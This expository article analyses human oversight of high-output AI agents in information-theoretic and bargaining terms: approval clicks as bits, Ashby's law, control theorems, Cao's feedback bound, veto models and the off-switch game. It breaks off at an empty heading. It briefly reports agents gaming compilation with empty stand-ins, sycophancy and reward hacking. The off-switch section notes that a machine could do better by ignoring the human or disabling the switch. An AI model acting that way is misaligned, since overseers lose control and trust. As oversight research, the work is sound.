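# Low-Bandwidth Human Supervision of High-Output AI Systems

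## The setting: large AI outputs, small human signals

In low-bandwidth supervision, a person can take in or send back only a small amount of information compared with what an AI system produces. Researchers were already writing about "low bandwidth oversight" in 2018, when the systems they had in mind were mostly hypothetical. People now face this limit every day when they work with AI agents, which carry out tasks through long runs of actions such as searching files, running commands and editing code.

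A programmer asks a coding agent to move a company's billing software to a new database. Over an afternoon, the agent runs 300 commands and writes a change of 10,000 lines. Before each command it shows an approval prompt, a request that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. The programmer clicks "approve" 300 times, then once more to accept the finished change. The programmer is the overseer, the person who judges the system's output, alone or with tools, and can approve, reject or correct it. The intake channel is whatever the programmer can read, watch or inspect in the time available. The response channel is whatever the programmer can use to reply, in this case a button.

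The case is invented, but real sessions are similar. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, found that one user instruction led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and sometimes to more than 100 actions. Some projects produce far more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asks how anyone reviews a change of that size. In this case, the review relied mainly on automated tests and AI reviewers. At the end, one person tried some commands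 by hand and merged the new code into the project.

### Reading speed

According to Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, code review used to keep pace without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read faster than a junior colleague could write. Agents can now write code faster than engineers can read it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Assuming six short words per line, the billing change comes to 60,000 words, which would take a little over four hours to read at that speed. Sumner's million lines would take more than 420 hours, while the project itself lasted about 264 hours, including nights.

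These are minimum times, because Brysbaert's rate is for prose and because reading is only part of checking. A reviewer who wants to verify a change must also reconstruct what the code is meant to do, run the relevant tests and compare the result with the task, which, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, costs far more than clicking "approve". Even ordinary turns outrun the reader. An output of 2,400 words takes ten minutes to read, while the median turn in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lasted about 45 seconds from the moment the agent started work to the moment it stopped. (The first figure is an average and the second a median from a different sample, so the ratio is rough.)

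### What a click carries

We can compare a click with 10,000 lines by measuring both in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can identify one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

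Most real questions have one answer that is likelier than the other. Entropy gives the average information in an answer whatever the odds:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over the possible answers x, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 97 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.19 bits. Heads from that second coin carries log₂(1/0.97), or about 0.04 bits, because it is the expected result. Tails carries about 5 bits but comes up only 3 times in 100, so the weighted average is 0.19 bits.

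This coin is a reasonable model of the approval click because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the billing programmer follows that pattern, the 300 clicks carry at most 58 bits in total. This is an upper limit because some prompts are more predictable than others, which lowers the average information per click. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so an afternoon of approvals holds about as much information as a dozen-word sentence.

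Entropy counts every variation in the clicks, whatever its cause. Suppose a reviewer refuses three commands in a hundred by rolling dice. The clicks still have an entropy of 0.19 bits, yet they reveal nothing about the commands. The quantity that matters is mutual information, which is how many bits one variable reveals, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and reports the result over a noisy phone line, and the listener mishears one report in ten. The listener starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and ends with 0.47, so the report conveys 0.53 bits.

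Now let X be whether a command is harmful and Y the overseer's click. The mutual information is zero for the dice roller and for someone who approves every command unread. The second case is the extreme form of rubber-stamping, which means approving something without the examination that approval is supposed to certify. A long run of approvals doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because if one command in a hundred is harmful, a flawless reviewer would still approve the other 99. H(X) is then 0.08 bits, which is the most that even this reviewer's clicks could reveal on average.

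Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a channel can carry per use, taken over every possible mix of inputs:

C = max I(X;Y) over all p(x)

The phone line has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which the fair coin happens to reach. A prompt with two buttons has a capacity of 1 bit, but its user reaches that only by refusing half the commands, for reasons that depend on the commands themselves. Zheng and Meister give the example of a typist who must copy endless repeats of a single letter. She types as fast as ever but conveys almost no information, because the manuscript contains almost none. An agent that asks for approval of hundreds of routine commands puts its overseer in much the same position.

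### Which channel is tighter

Zheng and Meister also collected estimates of how fast people handle information, from 1950s laboratory work to recent video game records, and several of these estimates are relevant to supervision.

| Activity | Bits per second | Channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading English | 28–45 | intake |
| Listening to English narration | about 13 | intake |
| Pressing the key that matches one of several lamps | about 5 | response |
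| Typing English, expert | 10 | response |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 | response |

Their summary figure for human behaviour as a whole is about 10 bits per second, and they consider their rougher estimates reliable to within a factor of two. The rates count only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key changes the text and counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not. Likewise, a programmer who hesitates for half a minute before approving a command sends the same signal as one who approves it at once. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, as reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), argue that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement. Their objection makes little difference here because judging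 code is deliberate cognition.

The billing change contains 360,000 bits, assuming five letters and a space per word and one bit per character. Code is not English prose, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The programmer would need between two and four hours to read the change at Zheng and Meister's reading rates, or ten hours at 10 bits per second. In ten minutes, an expert typist could enter 6,000 bits into a comment box, but at Brysbaert's reading speed the programmer would have read only 4% of the change and could not comment on the rest. Reading limits the programmer's feedback more than typing does, so a bigger text box would not help.

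The agent can also show its plan before it starts. A programmer can read a 240-word plan in a minute. Suppose step four deletes the old backup before anyone has checked the new copy. If the interface offers only "approve" and "reject", the agent must guess after a rejection which step was wrong and why. The remark "verify the copy before deleting the backup" holds about forty bits and takes an expert typist four seconds. The programmer could also say it aloud. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that conversational English conveys about 13 bits per second, well below the 39 in the table because the estimate accounts for what a listener can predict from context. Even at the lower rate, ten seconds of speech can carry more information than a hundred clicks on "approve" or "reject".

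Sumner's project widened both channels, and clicking the merge button was the smallest part of the supervision. Before any code existed, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and later changed the agents' instructions when the agents went wrong. When they were replacing functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins, one new rule for the AI reviewers stopped this within hours. On the intake side, a test suite with more than a million checks reduced the new code's behaviour to a list of failures that a person could read.

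### Too few judgements, or judgements too late

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that is too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) describes an AI that takes so many actions that people don't have time to study them all, though they could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it. Shlegeris considers this case more central than the one that discussions of scalable oversight often begin with, in which an AI's actions have properties that no human could grasp. Because human time is limited, a project has to choose how much labour to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a fault the overseers will find. On this view, a good method gets better judgements out of the same human time.

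He expects this case because the first AI systems with very large effects may not be much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that would stay opaque even if the project spent its whole budget examining it, but very plausible that the action would get past reviewers working with the budget that is practical for a single action. He grants that this distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, since examining one would take more than the project's whole budget. The argument depends heavily on its premise about capability, and it is weaker in any field where the systems are far more capable than the people who check them.

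Shlegeris also separates two ways oversight of a given quality can fall short. One is that its throughput may be too low, so the budget does not cover enough judgements. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two filters for the same coding agent, one of which escalates five actions a day to a human reviewer and the other five hundred. (Escalation means passing a decision from the AI system to a person because of a rule or the system's own doubt.) Over an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 minutes per action with the first filter and less than one minute with the second. Software teams report this kind of shortage. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026), though a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

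Or the latency may be too high, so that judgements arrive too late to be useful. A hundred reviewers who answer the next morning have high throughput but also high latency, while one programmer watching the screen has low throughput and low latency. An agent that waits for permission gets nothing done in the meantime. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that when an automated check replaced most approval prompts, Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That figure measures the time between stops, not the hours lost to waiting, but it gives an idea of how often the old default needed a person to respond.

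### Lack of time and lack of expertise

More time helps only an overseer who would eventually get the answer right. The billing programmer may know the payment rules thoroughly and need only a day to review the change. If the change depends on cryptography that the programmer doesn't understand, they may still be guessing after a week. The overseer doesn't need to know the best solution to a problem, though, only how good the proposed one is, according to a reply in the discussion under Shlegeris's post.

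A lack of time and a lack of expertise look alike from the outside, since both can lead a reviewer to click "approve". In the survey that Kerner reports, only 26% said they were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and the figure doesn't show whether the others lacked time or knowledge. Extra reviewers or a shorter queue will help with a lack of time, but a lack of expertise calls for a different person, or for a method that turns the hard question into one the overseer can answer.

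The experts best able to judge the work also have more of it to read. In Anthropic's data, an instruction from a novice typically produced about 600 words of output, and one from an expert about 3,200. At Brysbaert's reading speed, the novice would need two and a half minutes to read the output and the expert more than thirteen.

### Where the small signal enters

During training, people score a model's outputs or pick the better of two, and the developer uses these labels to adjust the model. One label can influence a great deal of the model's later behaviour. Latency matters even though no user is waiting for the label. Shlegeris notes that online training, in which the model learns from its own fresh outputs, works worse when labels come late.

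A human signal that comes before an action works as a gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's original default, which was to ask before running a command or modifying a file. Accepting the 10,000-line change is also a gate, but it covers far more work than approving any single command. With a gate, the overseer at least knows that a decision is due.

While a system runs, the agent continues without asking the overseer, who watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. In a typical turn of 45 seconds, the overseer would have to notice one bad command among several, understand it and stop the agent before it does damage. The longest turns in Anthropic's data ran past 45 minutes, and someone can interrupt those only if they are still watching the screen.

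## How much control a few bits can give

The billing programmer's 300 clicks carry at most 58 bits, while the change they let through contains about 360,000. Whether so few bits can give the programmer control depends on what has to be controlled. A thermostat, for example, sends only one bit at a time but keeps a house warm all winter without measuring the weather. Theorems on the subject also use different measures of control.

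### Requisite variety

Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents the oldest of these results as a game. An opponent D picks a row of a table. A regulator R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R tries to keep the outcome the same whatever D does. To rule out easy tables, Ashby requires that no outcome appear twice in one column, so R needs a different column for each row to keep the outcome the same.

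His example has nine rows and three columns. At best, R can get the same outcome in three rows by using each column once. In the fourth row R has to reuse a column, and that column can't produce the same outcome again. Nine rows and three columns therefore leave at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In logarithms, the rule is

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of D's moves, R's moves and the outcomes, each measured as the log₂ of how many there are. Ashby named this the law of requisite variety. It needs no experiment to support it, because it only describes how one can arrange outcomes in a table.

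R must also find out which row D chose, so Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can deliver 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. The ten divisions have a combined variety of ten million bits a day, so both channels are far too narrow for complete regulation.

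A person who supervises a company's AI agents can be in much the same position as that general. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue this from Ashby's law in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing such agents. They say that the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while human cognitive variety stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails for mathematical reasons rather than because of poor management.

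### The one-bit thermostat

Suppose the weather, sunlight and open doors around a house can combine in 1,024 equally likely ways, which is 10 bits of variety. The thermostat can only turn the heater on or off, which is 1 bit. In practice the room stays comfortable, even though the formula above implies that at least 9 bits of variety should reach the temperature.

The formula doesn't apply here because the table breaks Ashby's rule against repeats. Say that half of the combinations leave the room too cold unless the heater runs, and the other half leave it comfortable with the heater off. As far as the temperature is concerned, there are only two kinds of day. Ashby covers such cases with an extra term. If each outcome appears k times in its column, then

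V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

Here k is 512, so the minimum is 10 − 9 − 1 = 0, and one bit is enough.

People often quote the law in a stronger form, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn write in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, that this form "does not hold in general" because it leaves out the extra term. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

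So only the variety that would affect the regulated quantity counts. A billing agent could move the database by a million different sequences of commands. Most of the differences between those sequences don't matter if the overseer cares only that old invoices stay unchanged, but a great many do if the overseer wants every line of code to follow the company's conventions. The argument in *The CASE Framework* starts from the variety of agents' behaviour as a whole, so it also needs the premise that a person has to counteract most of that variety.

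The mathematics that Telukunta and colleagues offer doesn't supply that premise. Their first condition for adequate oversight is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed H(O). The condition therefore holds for every overseer, including one who is asleep, and can't show that any oversight fails. Their second condition is V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where G is the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries. This one can fail, but whether it does depends on which differences in behaviour go into V_agents. Their practical advice, to plan for the peak load and give overseers tools that cut it down, is sensible without the claim of mathematical failure.

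Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law more cautiously. Janssen argues that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that choose their own paths, because the agents go on producing new behaviour after it. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The same report says that to regulate a legal condition, someone must make it measurable, sense it through a channel, connect it to a decision rule and tie that rule to an intervention. A thermostat meets all four requirements for temperature. An approval prompt provides the intervention, but often little of the other three.

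Real thermostats can't regulate perfectly, which the table doesn't show. Ashby describes a heated water bath whose regulator detects a cold flask only when the water starts to cool, so the better it holds the temperature, the less information it gets. It still works because small errors come before large ones, and a slightly cool bath does no harm. An overseer who waits for something to look wrong also relies on small, harmless errors coming first, but deleting the only backup has no smaller version that could serve as a warning.

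### What one observed bit can do

Ashby counts moves and outcomes. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much uncertainty a controller removes. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller acts without looking, as a hand brake does, while a closed-loop controller observes the system first. The theorem of Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), is

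ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each bit that the controller learns about the system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind action could remove.

For example, a dial with eight equally likely positions has 3 bits of uncertainty. The controller can turn it by any number of steps but can't see its position. Turning it blindly leaves all eight positions equally likely, so ΔH_open is 0. Now suppose the controller gets 1 bit of information, which shows whether the dial is in its upper or lower half. If the dial is in the upper half, the controller turns it back four steps, and otherwise leaves it alone. Four equally likely positions remain, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and no other use of that information could leave less.

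Noise reduces the value of a sensor reading in proportion to the information it removes. If the dial has two positions and the sensor misreads one time in ten, the reading carries 0.53 bits, the same as the noisy phone line, and the best correction leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

The blind term needs care, as a different example shows. A service has one of four equally likely faults, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty. Script A repairs faults 1 and 2, script B repairs faults 3 and 4, and each leaves the other faults unchanged. Running script A blindly leaves a 1/2 chance that the service works and a 1/4 chance each of faults 3 and 4. That is 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so the blind run removes half a bit. An overseer who knows which pair the fault belongs to can always pick the right script and remove all 2 bits, so one bit of knowledge adds 1.5 bits of control.

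This doesn't break the theorem. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a fuller version in which ΔH_open is the most entropy that any single action could remove from any starting distribution. Script A removes a full bit when only faults 1 and 2 are possible, so the limit in this example is at least 2 bits. A short answer from an overseer can do more than its length suggests if the agent already has good scripts and only needs to know which one to run.

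A system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong state. A dial stuck on the wrong number, for example, has no uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but the controller still has to bring the system to the right state.

### Errors that grow

In the dial example the system waits for the controller, but many systems don't. The data-rate theorem of control theory covers a system whose error multiplies by a factor a at each step, with |a| greater than 1. To keep such a system stable, the controller must receive more than log₂|a| bits per step.

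The reason is simple enough to work through. Suppose the controller knows that the error lies somewhere in an interval of width w. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal parts of that interval, and the controller corrects for the middle of that part. The system then stretches whatever error is left, so the new width is

|a| × w / 2^R

With a = 4, sending 1 bit per step lets the interval double at each step, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as wide. Two bits per step keep the width constant, but any new disturbance widens it permanently. Three bits halve it at each step. Touchette and Lloyd derive a matching limit for a chaotic system that stretches small differences by a factor of 2^λ per step: holding the system in place requires a channel that carries at least λ bits per use.

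A heated room has no such growth. If the thermostat breaks, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays there. The theorem requires no minimum rate for such a system, which is another reason one bit at a time works so well in a house.

Some software errors, such as a misspelt label, stay where they are, but a wrong assumption about how the old database stores refunds can spread into every file the agent writes afterwards. The theorem applies to code only by analogy, because a code base has no single error that grows by a constant factor, but it still gives a useful sense of scale. If clicks carry 0.19 bits per command, then even if all of that information concerned one error, they could keep it under control only if it grew by no more than about 14% per command, since 2^0.19 is about 1.14.

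A measure in *The CASE Framework* fits agents better. It is k, the average number of further errors that each error triggers. The aim is to keep k below 1 under the worst load, so that errors die out without anyone having to catch each one. Isolating groups of agents from one another can lower k without requiring any bits from the overseer.

The theorem is stated in bits per step, and if the agent stops for approval, a step can last as long as the overseer likes. If the agent keeps running, the error can grow while the overseer reads.

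### A password and an approval click

In some senses of control, an extra bit of observation can give more than an extra bit of control, although Touchette and Lloyd's theorem might suggest otherwise. A password is an example.

Suppose a channel delivers a million-bit message only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password, and otherwise outputs zero. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. Knowing the 50 bits of the password raises that to a million bits.

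The two results measure different things. In the password example, control means how many different outcomes the sender can choose among, or more precisely the mutual information between the sender's goal and the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much uncertainty about the system the controller removes. The locked channel has almost none to remove, because it outputs zero nearly every time. A sender who knows the password makes the output harder for an outsider to predict, since it could now be any message. The example doesn't contradict the data-rate theorem either, because the locked channel has no growing error.

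Ashby distinguished regulation, which keeps disturbances from affecting the outcome, from control, which makes the outcome follow someone's choice of target. A regulator that can hold the outcome at any value, whatever the disturbance, gives complete control to whoever sets the target.

An "approve" click works like the password, because the system on the other side checks for it. That one bit releases 10,000 lines of code into a company's billing system, and the code can't be released without it. If the agent could produce the click itself, the click would protect nothing, however carefully the person thought about the decision.

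One large difference is that the person who knows the password also writes the million-bit message, whereas the agent writes the 10,000 lines for the programmer. Once the agent has proposed a change, the programmer can only accept or reject it, so the click settles at most one bit of the outcome, even though the programmer can be responsible for a very large effect.

### Telling the system what is wanted

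An overseer who wants to specify the result, rather than just release it, has to tell the system which of many possible results is right. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often the system will then choose the wrong one.

Cao treats the overseer as a channel with two stages. What the person really wants, U, first becomes an internal judgement, H, and the judgement then becomes feedback, Y, such as a rating or a comment. The capacity C of the whole is at most that of the narrower stage, and Cao expects the narrower stage often to be the forming of the judgement. (Unlike channel capacity in the usual sense, these capacities are for a given distribution of targets.)

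Suppose there are M equally likely targets, each with an action that suits it. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and an action suited to another target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The derivation has three steps and uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to the chance of a wrong guess.

1. Before any feedback, the uncertainty about the target is log₂ M bits. Feedback removes at most C of them, so at least log₂ M − C bits remain.
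2. Let P be the probability that the system guesses the wrong target. Someone could remove all the remaining uncertainty by telling the system whether its guess was wrong, which takes at most 1 bit, and then, only if it was wrong, naming the right target, which takes at most log₂ M bits. On average that comes to no more than 1 + P log₂ M bits.
3. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than the information that would remove it. So log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P log₂ M, which gives P ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

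Each wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ, so the expected cost, or risk, satisfies

risk ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

If the right-hand side is negative, the floor is zero. Cao writes the formula in natural logarithms, where the 1 appears as log 2.

With about a million targets, log₂ M is 20. Let the right action have a loss of 0 and any other action a loss of 1, so ε = 0 and Δ = 1. The risk is then at least 1 − 2/20 = 0.9 with a capacity of 1 bit, and at least 1 − 11/20 = 0.45 with 10 bits. To reduce the risk to 0.05, the overseer would need a capacity of at least 18 bits.

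These are lower bounds on the risk, which can be much higher depending on how the feedback spreads its information. The table compares the lower bound with two kinds of overseer. The first usually says nothing useful but sometimes identifies the target exactly, often enough to average C bits. The second always gives a clear hint of C bits.

| Capacity C | Fano floor | Risk with occasional full answers | Risk with a constant C-bit hint |
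| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.999998 |
| 10 bits | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 18 bits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

A ten-bit hint still leaves about a thousand candidates, so the guess is nearly always wrong. When the guess must match exactly, occasional full explanations are far more useful than regular hints.

An almost correct answer is often good enough, and the floor is then much lower. Cao gives the example of ranking a list, with error measured as the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, so log₂ M is nearly 22, but two orders may differ in only one of 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45. With a capacity of 1 bit, the floor is 0.02, compared with 0.9 in the earlier case. Most wrong orders get more than one pair wrong, so the true risk is higher, but the formula can't guarantee this.

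The floor also depends on the assumption that all targets are equally likely. If information about billing software already lets the system rule out all but a thousand of the million targets, log₂ M drops to about 10, and the floor disappears for a ten-bit overseer. Cao's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the target is independent of the context the system can see.

### Do more labels help?

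The formula doesn't include m, the number of labels. Cao concludes that for a fixed capacity and a fixed number of targets, more samples alone can't lower the risk below the floor. Whether that is true depends on where the labels come from.

If the overseer forms a ten-bit impression of what the company needs and answers every question from that impression, even a million answers can't provide more information about those needs than the impression contains. The floor stays at 0.45, and Cao's conclusion holds.

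Now suppose the overseer goes back to the contracts or calls the customers before each answer. Each label can then provide new information about the same target. If each provides at most C bits, m labels provide at most mC, and the floor becomes 1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ M when ε = 0 and Δ = 1. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit. With one-bit labels, ten labels lower the floor from 0.9 to 0.45, and nineteen lower it to zero. Well-chosen questions narrow the possibilities, as in Twenty Questions. Some debate protocols narrow an argument in a similar way, so the number of bits the judge examines (judge queries) grows only with the logarithm of the argument's length.

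Unlike either of these overseers, the one in Cao's proof gives the system a single feedback signal about a single target, and the system has to act on it. In the paper's extension to a dataset of m samples, each sample has its own independently drawn target, and the total information about all the targets grows in proportion to m. Labels about other targets can't help with an unrelated one, so m drops out of the floor. But a developer who collects thousands of labels usually wants the model to learn a standard that all of them share, and the corollary doesn't cover that case.

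Real labelling falls between the first overseer and the second. People who work from the same instructions share some blind spots, so the second thousand labels will usually add less than the first thousand. A different person, or the same person with more time and better tools, can add information that repeating the question would not.

Cao also suggests that if training continues after the useful information runs out, the model keeps improving its score by fitting quirks of the feedback. This would be consistent with reports of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). The account fits the first overseer best, because that overseer's labels do stop providing new information about the target.

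### Agreement between unequal parties

The discussion so far has assumed one overseer with one target. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers a group of people and AI systems that must, with high probability, approximately agree on a list of objectives. It gives a lower bound on how much they must communicate, which grows with the number of objectives and the number of parties, even when every party has unlimited computing power. The bound is for the worst case, so some problems need that much communication, but an ordinary problem may need far less.

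Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, considers the opposite direction, from the AI system to the person. A party with little memory can't tell apart all the histories that a party with more memory can. Let the sender sort possible histories into |Q_A| classes and the receiver into |Q_B| classes, where each of the receiver's classes merges one or more of the sender's. If the parties meet all the classes equally often, the critical rate is

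R_crit = log₂|Q_A| − log₂|Q_B|

bits per step. Below it, the receiver will sometimes confuse situations that the sender treats differently, and no choice of code can prevent this. In one of Nixon's examples, a sender with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes and a receiver with a single state distinguishes 289. The critical rate is then about 1.4 bits per step.

The theorem assumes that both parties observe the same history and communicate over a noiseless channel. Neither assumption is safe for a programmer who occasionally looks at a coding agent's screen. There is also no simple way to count the classes of histories that a programmer can distinguish. Nixon describes applications to alignment as qualitative implications unless they follow directly from a theorem.

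Counting classes can also overstate the required rate. In Nixon's experiments, when the sender followed a structured policy and so met some situations much more often than others, the rate fell to as little as a nineteenth of what the class counts implied.

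## What a veto can and cannot enforce

Political scientists and economists have studied accept-or-refuse choices like the programmer's since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures and budget votes. Their models show how much a reviewer can achieve by only accepting or refusing proposals. We assume for now that the reviewer understands every proposal, so any weakness comes from the rule itself and not from haste or inattention.

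### The agenda setter

In some American states, a school board proposes a budget and residents vote on it. If they reject it, the district falls back on an amount set by law. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes this as a "take it or leave it" choice. Only the board, which the paper calls the agenda setter, can write proposals, so voters can't hold out for a budget they like better.

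In an example with one reviewer, outcomes lie on a number line. The status quo is 0, the reviewer's ideal is 3 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal. The reviewer loses 3 at 0 and no more than 3 anywhere between 0 and 6. If an indifferent reviewer says yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, the reviewer will accept any proposal in that range. The proposer offers 6, which cuts its own loss from 10 to 4 and leaves the reviewer's at 3. The proposer gets the whole benefit of the change, and the approval shows only that the reviewer didn't prefer 0 to 6.

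A reviewer with ideal v and a status quo q below it accepts anything between q and 2v − q, so a worse status quo lets the proposer go further past v. If v is 3, the upper limit is 4 when q is 2 and 8 when q is −2. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that voters may be better off when the board can levy some tax without asking them, because the threat of having no budget at all makes them accept a large one. A programmer whose old database will stop working next month is in a similar position, and may approve a migration very different from the one they wanted.

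### Asking for several options

If the reviewer asks for three options instead of one but lets the agent choose them, the agent can offer 6, 8 and 10, and the reviewer ends up at 6 again. Options help more when the reviewer controls how they are spread. Given 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the reviewer takes 2 or 4 and loses 1 instead of 3.

Choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight conveys at most 3 bits. Five options plus a refusal make six choices, which convey at most about 2.6 bits. This bound doesn't limit how much the choice can improve the outcome, since one bit is enough to pick a perfect candidate over a poor one.

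The limit is tighter when the candidates are random samples from one model. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), picking the best of n samples shifts the distribution of outputs from the model's usual one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats. For eight samples, that is 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits. It is less than 3 bits because the best of eight is sometimes a mediocre answer among worse ones.

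A proposer who doesn't know the reviewer's ideal has a reason to offer a menu without being asked, because the reviewer might veto a single bold offer. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) works out the proposer's best menu. If ideals near the status quo are more likely than distant ones, the best menu contains everything between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, and a reviewer whose ideal lies in that range gets exactly what they want. A reviewer who seems more likely to agree with the proposer gets fewer options.

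But a menu can hurt the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer's ideal is 4 with probability 0.2 and 7 with probability 0.8. The highest single offer that both types would accept is 8. If the proposer offers a choice of 4 or 10, a reviewer with ideal 4 takes 4, while one with ideal 7 is equally far from both and takes 10. The average outcome rises from 8 to 8.8, which suits the proposer, but the reviewer with ideal 7 ends up 3 away from the ideal instead of 1. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) shows that a patient proposer can sometimes do about as well without a menu, by offering 4 first and insisting on 10 after a refusal. An agent that revises its proposal after each refusal isn't necessarily getting closer to what the reviewer wants.

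### The off-switch game

In these models the proposer wants something different from the reviewer and must accept the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine that aims only to benefit the human would leave the veto in place. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

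| Machine's choice | Human would allow | Human would switch off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the machine estimates that U is +4 with probability 3/4 and −4 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A human who knows U will stop the action when it is bad, so waiting is worth 3. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad values of U.

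If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 3 − 4e. At an error rate of one in four, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above that rate, the machine serves the human better by ignoring the human's choice. Waiting is also worth only 2 if the human approves everything, so asking adds no value.

The paper uses a milder kind of error, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

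σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice depends on U. The second is the loss that overruling would cause if it were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

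Designers could make the machine less certain so that it waits more often. But a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies also chooses worse actions, and this loss grows with the number of available actions. The model also assumes that the human is the only source of information about U. If the machine had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide.

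### Private information

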